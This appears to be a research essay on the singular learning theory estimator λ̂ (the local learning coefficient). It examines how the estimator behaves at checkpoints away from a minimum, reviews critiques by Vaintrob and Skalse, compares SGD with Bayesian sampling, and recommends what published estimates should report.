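The right-hand side doesn't contain the checkpoint's own loss, so if the pull is weak and the chain settles, the sum on the left approximates the free energy of the surrounding basin from any starting point in it. In the earlier example with one direction of curvature 1 and a gradient of 0.01, the estimate is −3.12. Multiplying it by log n gives −43.1, and the excess loss adds 50, for a total of 6.9, which is the value λ = 1/2 implies. But because the sum describes the basin, two checkpoints in the same basin get the same value.

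The estimate depends on coordinates for a more basic reason. Wherever the gradient is not zero, we can use the loss itself as one of the coordinates. For example, near w = 0 the loss w + w²/2 becomes u if we set u = w + w²/2, and its curvature disappears. Any local measure of the loss that didn't depend on coordinates would therefore take the same value at every sloping checkpoint, which is why the volume exponents on a slope came out as constants. The curvature that λ̂ picks up there depends on how we parameterize the network as well as on the function it computes. That curvature may still matter for training, because SGD moves in the same coordinates.

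The change of coordinates works only up to the nearest stationary point, because no such change can remove that point. With a slope of 0.001 and a curvature of 1, the minimum is 0.001 away, while samples at nβ = 72,382 spread over about 0.004, so they reach past it.

The generalisation formula has a further gap, even at a minimum. Daniel Murfet says in episode 31 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2024) that nobody has systematically worked out how the theorem's posterior average relates to the test error of a single SGD run.

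On a slope, the excess loss can also be much larger than the effect that the theorem describes. For λ = 100 and a million examples, λ/n is 0.0001 nats. A checkpoint that barely meets the 5% rule has an excess loss of about 0.00007 nats, or about two-thirds of λ/n. An excess loss of 0.01 nats would be a hundred times λ/n.

### A nearby minimum

The most natural reading is that λ̂ approximates the learning coefficient of a minimum close to the checkpoint. Lau and colleagues derived the estimator for this purpose, and their results at the training endpoints of deep linear networks support the reading there. If the reading is correct, the estimate should hardly change when we descend to the minimum before estimating, and it should stay level over a range of nβ and γ. A large drop in the estimate after descent would refute the reading.

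Chen and Murfet's account of coarse resolution supports a weaker assumption, that the checkpoint lies near a minimum of a simplified loss. Murfet suggests something similar in the interview, though he calls it a guess. A large model learns many things at once, so its loss can keep falling as it memorises the names of US presidents, even after the weights responsible for some other skill have settled. The checkpoint is then on a slope of the full loss but near a stationary point for part of the network or part of the data.

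This weaker version is harder to refute, because we can always suppose a different simplified loss. One fair test is to choose the part in advance, for example one attention head and one kind of text, and check that the gradient restricted to it is small. Another test is to vary nβ. If the weak patterns are much weaker than the strong ones, the estimate should level off at some intermediate nβ before it rises again.

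### A cost at one scale

A more modest reading needs no minimum at all. Write t for nβ, and let F(t) be the free energy of the localised posterior, with the checkpoint's loss subtracted and the Gaussian pull normalised as a prior. Then

λ̂ = dF/d(log t)

For any weights, t and γ, the estimate is exactly the rate at which the free energy grows as we give the loss more weight. It measures how much perturbing the weights raises the loss, at the scale set by t and γ. This matches Cai's description of the estimate as a finite-scale response.

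Physicists will recognise a system with energy L_n at temperature 1/t. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning, but not the thermodynamic theory*, Vaintrob proposes using the vocabulary of physics for such measurements and calls λ̂ a heat capacity. Strictly, the heat capacity is the variance version of the estimator, and the two are related by

t²·Var[L_n] = λ̂ − dλ̂/d(log t)

The heat capacity and λ̂ agree only where λ̂ doesn't change with t. In the one-direction example, the heat capacity is 0.50 and λ̂ is −3.12. Comparing them at a single setting therefore shows whether the estimate has levelled off, provided the chain has settled. The "learning capacity" of Daiwei Chen, Wei-Kai Chang and Pratik Chaudhari is a heat capacity of this kind, with the number of examples in place of the inverse temperature.

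The reading is also close to the flatness measures in PAC-Bayes theory. PAC-Bayes theorems bound the test loss of a network with randomly perturbed weights by its average training loss under the perturbation plus a penalty, which grows with the KL divergence between the distribution of perturbed weights and a prior. λ̂ is the rescaled rise in training loss, so it covers only the first term. At a minimum with a weak pull, a direction of curvature h adds 1/2 to λ̂ whatever h is, but its penalty keeps growing with log h. The estimate also isn't a valid bound, because the theorems require a prior that doesn't depend on the training data, and the Gaussian pull is centred on weights that came from training.

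This reading restates the formula, so nothing could refute it, but experiments can refute the claim that λ̂ never measures anything more. If the estimate stayed level while nβ changed by a factor of 100 or more, and matched a known coefficient, it would be measuring an exponent and not just the loss difference at one scale.

### A local Bayesian model

Murfet and his co-authors treat each checkpoint as the centre of its own Bayesian model, which Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) call the "local Bayesian model" in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*. Its prior is a Gaussian centred at w*, and its posterior is the localised posterior. The estimate is one of many averages we can take over that posterior, and it is well defined even when w* is on a slope.

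This is safe as a definition. The empirical claim behind it, which Wang and Murfet call structural Bayesianism, is that the local posterior reflects the network's internal mechanisms. That claim would fail if averages over the posterior didn't predict how networks respond to changes in their data or weights.

Hitchcock and colleagues tested one such prediction. They trained a transformer with 15 million weights on 16 × 16 grids in which each site is occupied or empty, keeping only grids where occupied sites connect the bottom to the top. A smaller value of the parameter h makes each site less likely to be occupied. At checkpoints throughout training, they estimated susceptibilities, which measure how an average over the local posterior responds to a small change in the data. The contribution from sites that had to be occupied for a connection to exist was larger at smaller h, and they concluded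 that sparser grids make connection easier to learn. When they retrained the model on data biased towards small h, it learned more quickly to produce connected grids.

This is good evidence that the local posterior carries information at checkpoints far from a minimum, but weaker evidence that λ̂ does. A susceptibility is a covariance, so subtracting a constant from the loss doesn't change it. It therefore avoids the largest source of error in λ̂, a baseline that is wrong because of the checkpoint's excess loss, although the samples still drift toward lower loss.

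### A ranking without a scale

Many users would be satisfied with knowing that one network's coefficient is higher than another's. Murfet takes a similar view in the interview. He says that researchers have basically no idea whether the estimates are accurate for language models and that the absolute values are most likely wrong, but he trusts changes in the estimate more. He doesn't see how anyone could check the absolute values in larger models without a fundamental theoretical advance.

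But even a ranking depends on the settings. Suppose network A has 100 directions of curvature 10 and network B has 200 directions of curvature 0.5, both at exact minima.

| Settings | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| nβ = 21.7, γ = 100 | 34 | 10 |
| nβ = 72,382, γ = 1 | 50 | 100 |

The true coefficients are 50 and 100, so the first row puts them in the wrong order. Both rows are accurate averages, and neither involves a slope. A ranking is worth reporting only if it stays the same when nβ and γ change. If it reverses, the two networks differ in different ways at different scales.

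### Do singularities survive in real networks?

Vaintrob accepts that singular learning theory is mathematically correct. For any fixed network and data distribution, there is a dataset large enough for the theory's formulas to hold. He objects that the required size may be exponential in some power of the number of weights, so real training never reaches it.

He also argues that exact singularities are fragile, because almost any small change to the loss function removes them. If a network's activation functions can only approximate a rule, the network lacks the singularity of the exact solution, and at infinite data its coefficient should be close to that of an ordinary non-degenerate model. Degeneracies built into the architecture remain, such as the freedom to rescale the weights on either side of a neuron, but he considers these small compared with the effects that researchers measure.

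One of Vaintrob's examples is a product of two matrices trained to reproduce a weight matrix from a real network. The theory's prediction is useful if some singular values of the target (the strengths of its independent components) are zero and the rest are clearly larger. In real weight matrices, most singular values fall off gradually, roughly as i^(−0.3) to i^(−0.5) for the i-th largest. Vaintrob finds that treating the small ones as zero gives the wrong free energy, and even the wrong rate of growth.

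As a simplified example, suppose the curvature of a network's i-th direction falls off as i^(−0.4). A direction contributes at least half its full amount if its curvature exceeds γ/(nβ). When this threshold is 0.1, about 320 directions exceed it, and doubling nβ raises that number to about 1,790. The estimate keeps growing with nβ until nearly every direction counts, and it never levels off at a value we could call the coefficient.

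His other example is modular addition with squared error. A calculation for wide networks gives a leading free energy term in which each neuron contributes a fixed amount, and he reports that experiments confirm this. That amount comes from a numerical integral and isn't rational, whereas exact learning coefficients always are.

The main reply is that theory alone cannot settle the question. Murfet grants in the interview that the formulas hold only asymptotically and that the neglected terms could spoil the predictions in real systems, and he regards the question as empirical. Chen and Murfet's result about weak patterns also suggests conditions under which a simplified loss with exact singularities could still describe the estimate, even though the true loss has none.

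The main open question is whether real networks have a gap between strong and weak patterns. A sweep over nβ would help answer it, because λ̂ should plateau if there is a gap but not if pattern strength falls off gradually. Vaintrob believes that λ̂ doesn't level off as the theory predicts in the regimes people care about, but the post leaves the argument for later. He thinks highly of much of the empirical work, including studies that link λ̂ to the description length of learned algorithms, and objects only to explaining the results by singularities. His vocabulary fits a checkpoint on a slope better, because there is no singularity there to expand around.

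### Does a low coefficient mean a simple function?

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse argues that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise. To do so, it would have to show that a low learning coefficient implies a simple function, and that a simple function predicts new data well. He disputes the first step because how degenerate a function's weights are depends on how the model maps weights to functions, and we can design a model in which complicated functions have more degenerate weights than simple ones.

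His example is a polynomial with 15 weights:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

The constant function 1 and the function x⁴ both fit a single training example at x = 1, y = 1. If we treat each function in turn as the true one and have enough inputs to tell polynomials apart, the rules for combining learning coefficients give exactly 1/2 for each of the five terms, whether or not it is zero. Every function then has λ = 5/2. Only the multiplicity differs, and it slightly favours the constant. Skalse argues instead that x⁴ has the lower learning coefficient, because more directions in weight space leave it unchanged.

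The example works if the model is changed slightly to f(x) = a + (1 + u³)x⁴. This model can represent x⁴ at u = 0, where the loss grows as the sixth power of u, so λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. It can represent a constant only at u = −1, where the loss is quadratic and λ = 1. The model therefore favours the more complicated function, and Skalse's general point stands.

Murfet accepts that the two notions of complexity can differ. In his reply under the post, he says that λ measures how hard it is to represent a distribution with a particular model's weights, and was never meant to measure how complex the distribution itself is. Skalse thinks that low coefficients probably do correspond to simple functions in neural networks, but he objects to treating this as something the theory has shown.

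A lower λ̂ isn't evidence that one network computes a simpler function than another when their architectures differ. When the architecture is the same, a lower λ̂ is a hint of a simpler function, but it needs checking against the functions themselves.

### Is SGD anything like Bayesian sampling?

Some critics see no reason for SGD to end up at unusually degenerate weights, since the theory is about a Bayesian posterior. Skalse raises a related doubt with a two-weight example in which a random walk visits the most singular point more often than any other point but still spends most of its time elsewhere. The general gap between SGD and Bayesian learning doesn't worry him, because he considers their results empirically similar.

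One reply is that SGD's noise is uneven. According to *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, experiments have found that the noise is proportional to the Hessian near degenerate critical points. The noise then moves SGD in steep directions but hardly at all in flat ones, so SGD leaves sharp regions and gets stuck in flat ones.

The two-weight network a·b·x shows the mechanism exactly. Take inputs of size 1, and let e be the average error that enters a batch's gradient. A step of SGD with learning rate η changes a by −ηbe and b by −ηae, and multiplying out gives

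a² − b² → (a² − b²)·(1 − η²e²)

Without noise, e goes to zero and the difference stops changing, but with noise it keeps shrinking. At η = 0.1 and a noise variance of 0.01, it falls by a factor of about 2.718 in about 10,000 steps. If the true relation is y = 0, the product ab also stays near zero, so both weights shrink towards the origin, where the two lines of solutions cross. *Stochastic collapse AND (explainable AI/neuro OR beating power laws)*, a talk at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, describes a similar effect in deep networks, where SGD collapses to simpler subnetworks with many dead or redundant neurons.

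But this mechanism favours low curvature, which doesn't always mean a lower λ. If the true relation is y = 6x, the same noise moves the weights along the curve ab = 6 towards the points where a and b are equal. The curvature there is 12, compared with 37 at (1, 6), but λ is 1/2 everywhere on the curve. Even at the crossing in the y = 0 case, λ is 1/2 and only the multiplicity is higher.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, offer a more general answer. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which the low-loss weights are the pores and the learning coefficient acts as a fractal dimension. If SGD reaches a local steady state, they derive that the probability of finding it at weights w is proportional to

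exp(−L_m(w)/D)

where L_m is the loss on m examples, in units where the friction constant is 1. The diffusion coefficient D depends on λ and on how freely SGD can move through the region. This is the Bayesian likelihood at a different temperature, so within one region SGD would act like a tempered Bayesian sampler.

To test this, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many identical small networks on a two-dimensional toy dataset and grouped the solutions into clusters. SGD and the sampled posterior favoured different clusters, but after the correction for temperature they nearly agreed, with a KL divergence of 0.009. However, Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose the correction's length scale by comparing the predicted and observed distributions, so some of the agreement comes from fitting.

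Their other tests provide less evidence about λ than they seem to. The theory predicts that the spectral dimension, which measures how fast SGD spreads out, never exceeds λ. They calculate this dimension by multiplying 2λ̂ by the exponent with which the weights move away from their starting point, so the prediction holds whenever that exponent is at most 1/2, even if λ̂ is a poor estimate of λ. The test therefore confirms only that SGD moves more slowly than an ordinary random walk late in training.

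Hennick and De Baerdemacker note that SGD may have no such steady state, because noise in the labels can keep the weights circulating. The derivation also assumes large batches and doesn't cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam. Wang and Murfet describe the match between SGD and the posterior as a hypothesis.

If the hypothesis were true, it would create a problem for the estimator. A sampler doesn't sit at the minimum. Suppose SGD samples a basin at an effective inverse temperature t_s, and the estimator uses t = nβ. The checkpoint's excess loss is then λ/t_s on average, and with a weak pull the estimate averages

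λ̂ ≈ λ·(1 − t/t_s)

If SGD and the estimator have the same temperature, the estimate is zero on average, however complex the network is. To keep the error below 5%, SGD's temperature has to be less than a twentieth of the estimator's. So the argument that SGD is nearly Bayesian isn't enough to justify using its checkpoints as base points. We also need to know SGD's temperature, which the excess loss measures most directly.

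### Does the estimate predict anything else?

The strongest support for an imperfect measure is that it predicts something its formula doesn't contain. Compression is a natural test, because the volume law gives the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights more precisely. *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, by Urdshals and colleagues, reports that estimates for the Pythia language models correlate closely, and in some cases linearly, with how well the models withstand compression. The compression methods include storing the weights at lower precision and replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones.

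This result matters here because language models are unlikely to be at a minimum, but it doesn't show that the estimates are learning coefficients. Rounding every weight to a grid of spacing Δ raises the loss by about Δ²·tr(H)/24, so the coarsest grid that keeps the loss acceptable depends on the trace of the Hessian. When the pull toward the checkpoint is strong, λ̂ is also proportional to that trace, apart from the slope term. We would therefore expect the correlation even if λ̂ measured only how much the loss rises at one scale of perturbation, whether or not there are singularities.

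When we round the weights, halving the tolerated loss requires a grid finer by a factor of √2, which adds half a bit to every weight, including those that don't matter. Only a method that finds the flat directions and adds no precision along them could reduce the total increase to λ bits.

Compression can help test whether a slope is distorting λ̂ at a checkpoint. Rounding errors are as likely to move the weights up the slope as down, so to first order the slope cancels out of the loss increase. In a basin that curves upwards, however, the slope always lowers λ̂. If λ̂ predicts compressibility at the end of training but is too low to match it at early checkpoints, the slope is a likely cause.

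Wang and Murfet used the estimate to change what networks learn. They trained transformers to recognise correctly nested parentheses, on data that a network can classify perfectly either by checking the nesting or by just counting whether there are as many opening as closing parentheses. Test sequences with equal counts but wrong nesting show which rule a network has learned. With the original data, the networks correctly classified 31% of these sequences on average, so most of the networks were counting.

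They then looked for training examples that raised the estimate for one kind of solution more than for the other, generated more of them, and trained 100 new networks on each modified dataset. Adding nearly nested sequences raised the estimate for the nesting networks but hardly changed it for the counting ones. All 100 networks trained on this dataset learned to count, and average accuracy on the test sequences fell to 0.4%. This is what the theory predicts if SGD prefers the solution with the lower coefficient.

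Wang and Murfet designed the other dataset to raise the estimate for the counting networks. It instead lowered the estimates for all the networks, and lowered them more for the nesting networks. Accuracy still rose to 50%, as the new gap between the estimates would suggest. Wang and Murfet think the changes to the data may have been too large for their linear approximation.

Part of the fall could also have come from a slope, because Wang and Murfet measured these estimates on networks trained on the original data. Running the descent test on each modified dataset would show how much. The added examples also change the gradients during training, so they could have steered SGD towards one rule even if posterior volume played no role. Still, the effect went in the predicted direction both times, which is better evidence than a correlation would be.

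### What to claim and what to report

The table lists claims that people make from LLC estimates and what each one needs.

| Claim | Can an estimate support it? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This checkpoint has a learning coefficient of about 350 | Only near a minimum | A small drop in the descent test, a plateau in nβ, and a sampler checked on known values |
| Perturbing the weights costs network A more than network B at this scale | Yes, at any checkpoint | The same data, nβ and γ, and a separate figure for the slope term |
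| The network became more complex between two checkpoints | Partly | A corrected curve, and the loss, gradient norm and weight norm alongside it |
| A Bayesian learner would prefer solution A to solution B | Only for two minima | The loss at both, and β = 1/log n |
| SGD found A because its coefficient is lower | No | Repeated training runs, and changes to the data that shift the coefficients |
| A will do better than B on new data | No | Loss on held-out data |
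| A computes a simpler function than B | No | Evidence about the functions themselves |
| A will withstand compression better than B | As a prediction | Compressing both |

A published estimate should come with n, β, γ, the exact form of the pull, and the loss that the chains sampled. It should also come with the sampler, step size, batch size, number of chains, chain length and burn-in, as well as how many chains were discarded and why. The two most useful figures for the checkpoint itself are the full-data gradient norm and the drop in loss during noise-free descent.

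Most of this fits into a sentence or two, for example: "At step 8,000, λ̂ was 140 ± 3 at nβ = 1,000 and γ = 10, from 20 chains with none discarded. The gradient norm was 0.2, and noise-free descent with the same pull lowered the loss by 0.004." A reader can work out that the slope lowered the estimate by about 4. Repeating the measurement at nβ = 300 would show whether the estimate depends on the scale.
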